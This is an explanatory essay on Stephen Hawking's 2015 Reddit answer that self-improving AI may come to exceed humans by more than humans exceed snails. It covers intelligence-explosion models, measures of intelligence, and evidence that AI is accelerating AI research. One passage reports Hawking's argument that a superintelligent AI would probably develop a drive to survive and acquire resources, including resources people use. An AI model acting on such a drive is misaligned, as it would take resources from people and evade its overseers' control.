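# Stephen Hawking's 2015 Reddit warning about machines that exceed us by more than we exceed snails

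## What Hawking was asked and what he wrote

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist, best known for his work on black holes. In his last years he also became prominent for warning about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 October 2015, users of the discussion website Reddit received his answers to questions they had sent in over the summer. One user had asked whether a creature can ever become more intelligent than its creator. In a three-sentence reply, Hawking wrote that this is possible, and that the critical point is when an AI becomes better than humans at designing AI and can improve itself without human help. If that happens, he wrote, the eventual result may be machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

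Hawking's claim is conditional and gives no date. The snail comparison makes both facts easy to miss.

### How the questions reached him

In a Reddit AMA ("Ask Me Anything"), users put questions to a guest, who normally replies live. This takes about an hour, according to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking on Reddit*, or a few hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?* (2015). Hawking couldn't reply live because amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a motor neurone disease, had left him paralysed, and he wrote through a computer at a few words a minute at most, as Feltman (2015) explained in *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA*.

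The moderators of r/science, Reddit's science forum, split Hawking's AMA ("ask me anything") session in two. From 27 July to 4 August 2015, users posted questions and voted for their favourites. Hawking then chose which to answer and wrote at his own pace, and the moderators posted his answers in the thread on 8 October. Darrow (2015), in *Here’s your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*, quoted the moderators' plan, under which Hawking would select the questions "he feels he can give answers to". The forum was used to hosting scientists, though not at this pace. Hara, Abbazio and Perkins (2019), in *An emerging form of public engagement with science*, described how r/science ran up to five AMAs a week between January 2014 and May 2018, after checking that the hosts were the scientists they claimed to be.

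The sponsors, Nokia and WIRED, issued a press release on the morning the answers appeared. *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology, Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports over nine thousand comments and calls the thread the third-largest AMA in Reddit's history. CNNMoney's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* describes the nine thousand comments as questions, though comments need not be questions. Hawking answered 11 questions by CNNMoney's count, or nine by the count in Quartz's *Stephen Hawking*, and a few were about things like his favourite song and film.

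Hawking chose the question about creatures and creators himself, out of thousands of comments, and had two months to word his reply, so it seems reasonable to take a word like "may" as deliberate. But the answer is short, probably because every word took him effort, and he wasn't there live for users to ask what he meant.

The AMA was also part of a sponsored campaign, #maketechhuman, which the telecommunications company Nokia and the technology magazine WIRED started in March 2015 to discuss whether technology serves people. According to WIRED and Nokia's *WIRED & NOKIA LAUNCH MAKETECHHUMAN* (2015), the campaign was to run until November, with articles and videos from WIRED's Brand Lab, and it opened with an AMA by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Hawking disclosed the connection in his first post on the thread, which Lachenal quoted in *Stephen Hawking’s Reddit AMA to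 Focus on Artificial Intelligence*, calling himself "part of a campaign enabled by Nokia". The campaign gave him a platform and a theme, but it can hardly have been the source of his opinions, which he had published before it existed.

In May 2014, while the science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Hawking had written an article for The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles into something that computes better than a human brain, cited the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that such machines could keep improving their own design, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the risks. Hawking went further that December in an interview reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial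 intelligence could end mankind*. He said full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" while slow biological evolution held people back. In January 2015 he signed a much milder open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), along with leading AI researchers such as Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want, and did not predict that machines would overtake people.

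### The user's two questions

The open letter prompted the question. The user quoted its recommendation that AI be "robust and beneficial", found this reasonable enough, and took it as the starting point for a debate about whether AI could surpass humans at all. The user then asked two numbered questions, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced in full in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Hawking was on the institute's scientific advisory board.

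In the first question, the user suggested that one might think a creature can't become more intelligent than its creator, and asked whether Hawking agreed. If he did, how could AI ever threaten the people who made it? The second question asked where Hawking would draw the line of "It's enough" if AI could surpass us. In other words, how smart can people make AI while ensuring that it doesn't overtake them?

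The wording of Hawking's reply looks reliable. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) gives shorter questions than Tegmark's transcript, but the three sentences of the answer match word for word, including a small slip in the first ("a something").

### The answer, sentence by sentence

Hawking answered the questions in order, beginning with creatures and their creators. He wrote that it is "clearly possible" for a thing to become more intelligent than its ancestors, since humans evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors and Einstein was smarter than his parents.

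The user had asked about creators, but Hawking answered about ancestors. Apes did not design humans, and Einstein's parents did not design his brain. The two examples refute a general rule that intelligence can never rise from one generation to the next, but they don't show that people can deliberately build something smarter than themselves, which was closer to what the user wanted to know. Hawking and his co-authors made a better argument for that in the 2014 article: if nothing in physics makes the human brain the upper limit of intelligence, a smarter machine is at least possible. The first sentence of his answer only needs such a machine to be possible in principle, and the user had given no reason to think it wasn't.

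The second sentence opens with "The line you ask about", so it clearly answers the second question. The user had in mind a level of intelligence slightly below that of humans, but Hawking named a particular skill. He placed the line where an AI "becomes better than humans at AI design" and can therefore "recursively improve itself without human help". In recursive self-improvement, an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one still.

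These two phrases make up what can be called Hawking's condition, which is that an AI becomes better than humans at AI design and can improve itself without human help. This is narrower than "AI becomes smarter than us". A machine that beat people at chess, medicine and law would not meet the condition if people were still better at designing AI, and a machine could meet it while being poor at many other things.

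Hawking did not answer the part of the second question that asked how people could *ensure* that AI stays below them. He only identified the point where the situation changes, and did not write that people ought to stop there.

The third sentence begins "If this happens". "This" can only refer to the event in the second sentence, an AI crossing the line in AI design, not to AI progress in general or to the ancestors and Einstein. Readers can't tell what "this" means without the second sentence, which the sponsors' press release left out.

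Hawking also qualified what follows the "if". He wrote that "we may face an intelligence explosion", using Good's term for a runaway rise in machine intelligence as machines design better machines. Because he wrote "may", the explosion is only a possibility even after an AI has met the condition. He also wrote that the explosion "ultimately" leads to machines whose intelligence surpasses ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails", so he placed that gap at the end of the process. He did not write how long the process would take, and a reader could accept the whole sentence whether they expected it to take a week or a century.

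He had been less careful in the BBC interview ten months earlier, when he said that AI "would take off on its own", without any "may". The Reddit version is weaker and easier to defend. Perhaps he had become less sure, or perhaps he was choosing his words for a forum full of scientists.

### What he told the other users

Hawking doesn't discuss harm in the three sentences. They are compatible with a machine that exceeds us by as much as the comparison suggests and does us no harm. He gives his reasons for worry in his answers to other people.

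One of these was a teacher of AI whose classes always led to what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher thought that the software has no motives or evil in it and merely optimises a function that people wrote. The danger, in the teacher's view, is that it may behave unpredictably in unusual cases, as any complicated code may. Hawking largely agreed, and complained that the media often misrepresent what people like him say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, would be extremely good at achieving its goals. This would cause trouble if its goals were not aligned, meaning that they did not agree with what people want.

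Hawking illustrated the risk with someone in charge of a green hydroelectric project who finds an anthill in the area to be flooded. This engineer has nothing against ants and may not think about them much, but the project goes ahead and the ants can't stop it. The example shows how a gap in intelligence could hurt the weaker side without any ill will, while the snail comparison describes the size of the gap. The harm to the ants depends on the engineer wanting something incompatible with the anthill. If the engineer had also wanted to keep it dry, greater intelligence would have helped the ants.

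A biologist argued that living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favoured those that reproduce the most. An AI has no such history, so the biologist asked why anyone should expect it to be interested in taking over anything. Hawking agreed that people should resist anthropomorphising AI, and replied that a designed AI can in principle have any goals.

But Hawking thought the conclusion didn't follow, and he relied on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for this. Whatever goal an AI has, it is more likely to achieve it if it continues to exist and has more resources. An extremely intelligent AI will therefore "probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources" as a step towards that goal, even if it didn't evolve. Some of those resources may be ones that people were using.

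Hawking wrote "probably" here but "may" in the snail answer, so he was apparently more confident about how an extremely intelligent AI would behave than about whether an intelligence explosion would follow if his condition were met. The biologist had also asked why the threat should outweigh the benefits of creating "a sort of benevolent God", and Hawking did not answer that question directly.

Hawking thought AI could cause problems before it became superintelligent. When a user asked about mass unemployment, he replied that the outcome depends on who gets the wealth that machines produce. Everyone could live in leisure if the machines' owners share it, but most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners successfully lobby against sharing. He thought the trend so far was toward the second outcome.

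A recent graduate in AI and cognitive science asked whether Hawking was warning about current work, such as machine learning, or urging people to prepare early for something in the distant future. Hawking answered that he was urging early preparation. He said AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, and advised readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether it would arrive in their lifetime.

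A few months earlier, at Google's Zeitgeist conference in London in May 2015, he had predicted that computers would overtake humans within the next 100 years. Tech Monitor reports that he called this "likely", while Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes him as saying that computers "will" do it. The "likely" version does not really conflict with what he told the graduate, because a century is longer than most lifetimes and something can be likely without anyone knowing it for sure.

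Hawking's case for starting research early doesn't depend on a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. He wrote that when it does, it will probably turn out to be either the best thing that has ever happened to people or the worst. Working out how to make it beneficial might take decades, and nobody knows whether decades are available, so he argued for starting now rather than the night before somebody switches on the first such machine. In this answer he wrote of "when" human-level AI occurs, but he used "if" for AI that takes over its own design.

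## How AI that designs better AI could lead to an intelligence explosion

Hawking's answer depends on three premises: something can become more intelligent than what produced it, an AI could become better than humans at designing AI, and such an AI's repeated improvements to itself may lead to an intelligence explosion. He gave examples for the first but no argument for the other two. There was little evidence about AI that designs AI in 2015, but there is now a good deal, most of it from one company.

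### Whether a product can outdo its producer

Hawking's examples, that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents, don't settle whether a creation can surpass its creator. Two parents might have a brilliant child by chance, but a designer has to produce the result on purpose, and perhaps nobody can design something smarter than themselves.

The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this worry in a 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion. He required that human-level AI come from an "extendible" method, meaning one that people or machines can improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming or training a machine could be such a method, but reproduction is not, because getting better at having children doesn't make the children more intelligent.

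Programs that beat their programmers are better examples than Hawking's. None of the IBM engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue played nearly well enough to beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but the machine beat him in 1997. The engineers gave it a procedure for searching through moves and a way to score the resulting positions, so they didn't need to know the winning moves themselves. The machine could then search far more positions than any person.

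Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the AI company uses its Claude models to develop new ones, gives an example closer to Hawking's subject. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean real training runs would speed up 52-fold, but the comparison with a person working on the same code is still fair.

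Hawking's condition is that AI becomes better than humans at one particular ability, designing AI. Examples of machines surpassing their makers at one thing are enough to make this credible. Deep Blue, for instance, was better at chess than its engineers, though it was not more intelligent than them in any general sense.

### Whether AI could become better than people at AI design

Hawking borrowed the term "intelligence explosion" from I. J. Good. In the 1965 passage that Gizmodo quoted, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than itself. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent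 machine.

The step about design is valid, but it gives no reason to think anyone will ever build an ultraintelligent machine. Hawking's condition requires less, because it covers only AI design, and is easier to check.

The phrase "without human help" is harder to interpret. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement can involve AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not just one program rewriting its own code, as long as the improvements from one cycle help produce the next. The paper reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases where AI systems do much of the work with limited human direction, and it calls for a statement of how much people still do, and where.

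In 2026, people at Anthropic wrote little of the code but still made most of the big decisions. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold increase implies for research, of which coding is only a part. Assuming the new code was as good as the old, Kwa concluded that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree.

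Code carries out a design, so these figures don't show whether Claude can do the designing. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each attempt closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

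Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a piece of research. It found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour and showed various models the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with what the person did. Mythos Preview's suggestion won 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. This selection favored the models, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human's choice could be improved. On 127 other moments, when the person's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held generally, Claude would do better than people overall only if more than about two-thirds of human decisions were as weak as those in the first group.

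Choosing which problems to work on is another skill, and Anthropic admits that large gaps remain there. In August 2026 it published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals with experienced researchers' judgements of which proposal in each pair was better. The company estimated that human researchers agree with those judgements 77% of the time. Its model Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An AI could in theory disagree with the researchers and be right, but there is no particular sign of that here.

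Claude looks much stronger when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments, separately from how well they write code. Each model or person described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The eight tasks included selecting training data and training language models, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

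This is the best evidence that an AI can already beat good researchers at a central part of AI design. But the tasks gave it a clear score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two earlier models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained an invented component. The human experts didn't invent any either, so the tasks may simply reward skilful use of known methods. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how quickly they got there, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

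METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying the pace of the whole company by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment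 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A company can work twice as fast with AI and still need its human researchers. The assessment is therefore evidence that AI helps a great deal with AI design, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could do that work alone.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in its safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated without meeting Hawking's condition, which requires an AI that is actually better than people at AI design. Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic first wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but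 not on the assessment, thought that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not because of what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows Anthropic to meet the threshold on a forecast and with people still running the research.

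### Whether repeated improvement becomes an explosion

Suppose that an AI met Hawking's condition and that each generation designed a successor 10% more able than itself. After 50 generations, ability would have grown by a factor of 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117. If each gain were instead half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the AI could go on improving itself forever without human help and never exceed about 1.21 times its starting ability. The AI meets Hawking's condition in both cases, but only the constant 10% gains lead to anything like an explosion.

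Gains can also shrink more slowly. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), ability grows slowly, by a factor of about 1.56 over 50 generations, but it has no ceiling. So whether ability levels off depends on how quickly improvement gets harder, not just on whether it does.

The speed of improvement also depends on how long each generation takes. If every generation takes a year, the 117-fold gain takes 50 years. But if the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 and so on, which never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. The thirtieth generation would last about six hundredths of a second. An AI couldn't be trained and tested that quickly, so the halving would have to stop before then. And if the gains also halved with each generation, shorter generations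 would only bring the AI to 1.21 times its original ability sooner.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that real self-improving systems don't improve explosively. One of his main examples was science, where results help people produce more science and resources have grown exponentially. Chollet thought scientific progress had still been roughly linear, because discoveries get harder and larger groups spend more effort on coordination. He also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so someone who improved only the brain would soon be limited by the other three.

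Chalmers argued in 2010 that an intelligence explosion requires each increase in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, the gains don't shrink. He did not think this condition was certain to hold, and listed diminishing returns as a possible obstacle.

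I think Chollet's example is weaker than it looks, but it still weakens the case for an intelligence explosion. Human scientists have grown in number while their brains have stayed much the same. In Hawking's scenario the researchers themselves get better, which adds a source of growth that science has never had. But they would also be working on increasingly hard problems, and Chalmers's analysis doesn't guarantee that they would improve fast enough to keep up.

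Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expressed this race as a formula. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let *Ȧ* be the rate at which *A* improves, and *C* the capability of AI. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

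$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The term before the plus sign is the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find, as Chollet would expect. The product after the plus sign is the feedback Hawking had in mind, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Growth slows if the total is below 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong.

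Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, each one-point increase must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. This is consistent with METR's finding that progress had doubled, because Anthropic's computing power was also growing, while the formula assumes constant computing power. They think the 9% has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

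Computing power is the most discussed bottleneck, because AI researchers learn largely by running experiments. A fixed supply of chips may not matter much if a cleverer researcher can get by with fewer experiments. But if every new idea needs a large test, a million brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same machines. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far labour can replace experimental computing power from changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether the necessary experiments get bigger as the models do.

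In a 2025 study for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth considered a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving AI software with the same stock of chips. Historical estimates, including theirs, suggest that software progress did not sustain itself in the past, when people did the research. It is still unclear how much AI systems would add to that progress if they did the research.

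One possible answer, from Jaffe and Sherburn, is that an AI that designs better experiments gets more out of every hour on a chip, which partly makes up for a shortage of chips. They put their measured rate of improvement into Cunningham and colleagues' model and assumed a fully automated laboratory. In the model, progress then sustained itself across most of the plausible range of a key parameter, the return to better researchers. When a third of research spending still went to people, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because their tasks ran on one chip and had quick, clear scoring. But if the model is even roughly right, "without human help" is an important part of Hawking's condition, because a moderate amount of remaining human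 work could prevent the explosion.

If AI did 80% of a job instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace, the job would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so METR's finding is difficult for others to assess.

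Even a real acceleration might be brief or narrow. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, no AI can more than double that efficiency, and further progress then depends on the parts that AI is worse at improving. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, while abilities that are harder to test lag behind for lack of data. Good ruled this out by defining his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity. Hawking's condition is only about AI design, so his conclusion about intelligence in general also assumes that skill at designing AI eventually produces machines that are good at nearly everything else.

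## What it means to exceed us by more than we exceed snails

Hawking wrote that an intelligence explosion could end in machines whose lead over us in intelligence is larger than our lead over snails. This is a stronger claim than the common paraphrase that machines would be to us as we are to snails, which makes the two gaps equal. In Hawking's version, our lead over snails is the minimum for the machines' lead over us, and he set no maximum.

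Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already used a similar comparison to define superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He acknowledged that this assumes we can measure intelligence and compare it between very different systems. Hawking's claim depends on the same assumption, which he had little room to discuss in a three-sentence answer.

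### Why a ranking isn't enough

If Ann finishes a race ahead of Bea, and Bea finishes ahead of Cal, nobody can tell without their times whether Ann's lead over Bea was bigger than Bea's lead over Cal. Most people would accept the order snail, human, superintelligent machine, but to compare the gaps they would need a measure of intelligence that shows the size of each gap, as times do in a race.

Suppose a test gives a snail 1 point, a human 100 and a machine 250. The human leads the snail by 99 points and the machine leads the human by 150, so Hawking's description fits the machine. Taking the base-10 logarithm of each score changes them to 0, 2 and about 2.4. The order is the same, but the human's lead is now 2 and the machine's only about 0.4, so the description no longer fits. Squaring the original scores instead makes the machine's lead about five times the human's.

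| Scale | Human's lead over snail | Machine's lead over human | Original score a machine needs to fit Hawking's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 99 | 150 | more than 199 |
| Logarithms | 2 | about 0.4 | more than 10,000 |
| Squares | 9,999 | 52,500 | more than about 141 |

Someone free to choose the scale could make the description fit a machine barely smarter than us, or make it fail for any particular machine, however capable. Chalmers noticed the same problem with the argument for an intelligence explosion. If the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. His solution was to consider only measures that roughly match our intuitive idea of intelligence. This rules out silly scales, but I doubt anyone has a clear intuition about whether the step from a snail to a person is more like 99 points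 or 2.

### Candidate measures

Snails and humans can at least be compared by neuron count. The great pond snail has about 20,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion, according to *Neuropeptide Localization in Lymnaea stagnalis*. But *The unlimited potential of the great pond snail, Lymnaea stagnalis* gives the snail about 25,000, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argued that the human number could be between 61 and 99 billion.

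If we subtract neuron counts, the snail's count hardly matters, and a brain would need just over 172 billion neurons, about twice the human number, to exceed ours by more than ours exceeds the snail's. If we compare ratios instead, it would need about 4.3 million times as many neurons as we have.

The African elephant has already passed the lower of these thresholds. It has 257 billion neurons, according to *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), so by subtraction elephants exceed us by more than we exceed snails. Few people would conclude that elephants are superintelligent. About 251 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the elephant's specialised senses and movements, so it matters what the neurons are for. Nor can this measure be applied to a computer, which has no biological neurons.

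The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that depends on what an agent achieves and not on what it consists of. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game that pays out for correct guesses. The intelligence of an agent *π* is

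$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here *E* is the set of environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes *μ*. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, while a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better.

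This is close to what Hawking's comparison needs, since a snail, a person and a machine would all get scores on one scale, and the difference between two scores would be a difference in expected reward. Nobody can compute the scores, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a human would score, and wondered whether a human would do much better than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain serves the human senses.

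The scale also has a maximum. In the version that Leike and Hutter (2015) analysed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, every score lies between 0 and 1. If a snail scored 0.3 and a person 0.5, a machine would need more than 0.7 to fit Hawking's description. If the person scored 0.7 instead, the machine would need more than 1.1, which is impossible. So a machine can fit the description on this measure only if people are less than halfway from the snail to the maximum, and nobody knows whether they are.

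Another difficulty is that a program's length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes under some choice of reference machine. They consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory way to pick out a natural one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects the preference for simplicity that Legg and Hutter used to justify their weights.

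AI benchmark indices are much more practical, but they can't rank a snail. The Epoch Capabilities Index can put two AI models on one scale because both can attempt the same tests, and a snail can't read a question or write code. Giving it zero on everything wouldn't help, because a zero doesn't show whether a test-taker is slightly or far below the level of the easiest question.

Researchers can test snails' abilities. Pond snails learn through classical and operant conditioning and form long-term memories, according to *Identification of Putative Molecules for Adiponectin and Adiponectin Receptor*, and can learn to avoid a taste. But a test easy enough to show differences between snails would probably be too easy to distinguish a brilliant person from a superintelligence.

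### Whether "smarter" means anything

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks it is a mistake to look for a single scale of intelligence. In an essay for WIRED, Kelly (2017) named Hawking among the smart people who took the idea of superhuman AI seriously, and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could. In the version on his website, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly challenges readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and says there is no scientific evidence for such a ranking. He expected AIs to beat us in many dimensions, but did not expect any single AI to do everything better than we do.

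In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that someone could calculate an overall score for intelligence by dividing thinking into types of task and weighting them. But somebody else could choose different tasks and weights that are equally plausible and get a very different score. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising mistakes, so the choice of weights would matter a lot.

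How we weight different abilities matters less if one agent is better at nearly everything. If a machine beats people at mathematics, medicine, engineering, persuasion and every other ability on a long list, it comes out ahead whatever positive weights we choose. "Smarter than humans" then has a clear meaning, even though intelligence has many dimensions. A superintelligence would outperform humans in this way in virtually all domains.

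The word "virtually" is necessary because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can match another in every computable environment and beat it in at least one. For any two agents that behave differently, someone can design an environment that rewards the first one's choice forever and punishes the second's. A game could, for example, reward only agents that act like snails. This limits the reply to Kelly, but not by much, because a machine that lost only at such contrived games would still be smarter than us in any sense we care about.

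Kelly also thought that a general-purpose mind would do many things but none of them very well. That looks doubtful now that the same Claude models can both speed up code and design experiments better than skilled people. The models' results are uneven, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

Still, being better at nearly everything only ranks machines above us and us above snails. To show that the machines' lead over us is larger than our lead over snails, we would have to compare the leads ability by ability, using a separate scale for each. Chalmers showed that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence and can use specific abilities instead, such as programming and some kind of reasoning. It is harder to rescue the snail comparison this way. For memory, we could perhaps count the items that machines, humans and snails can each retain,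 but a snail can't do any algebra, so it's unclear how far ahead of it we are in that ability.

People understand and do things that no snail could learn with any amount of time or help. Hawking probably did not have a measurement in mind, and a natural informal reading is that machines might surpass us in the same way, by an even wider margin. This reading is vague, but a machine that thought exactly as we do, only twice as fast, would not fit it.

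### How much room there is above us

AI researcher Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought the idea of an intelligence explosion ignored realistic limits. In an October 2015 email quoted in Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking says we're going to get left in the dust*, he wrote that "informational and computational limits" cap the intelligence of people and machines alike. He wrote that computers could become smarter than people, and already were in many ways, but "they will not become omniscient!"

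Hawking had not claimed that they would. A limit would contradict him only if it ruled out a gap larger than the one between us and snails. In the earlier example, a maximum score of 1,000 would allow the machine with 250 points, but not the 10,000 points that the logarithmic scale requires. Dietterich did not say where the limit is.

Sometimes a person can already do as well as the available information allows. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. A person can work this out in a minute, and no superintelligence could do better. The need for experiments can impose a similar limit. Kelly pointed out that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

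Dietterich (2015) discussed the computational limit in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*. He explained that most interesting reasoning problems are so hard that a system has to find some simplifying structure in them, and that an explosion would require it to keep finding new structures. He also noted that few computer scientists or electrical engineers would claim that their research had reached its limits. He did not rule out an explosion, so his objection to Hawking is milder than it sounds.

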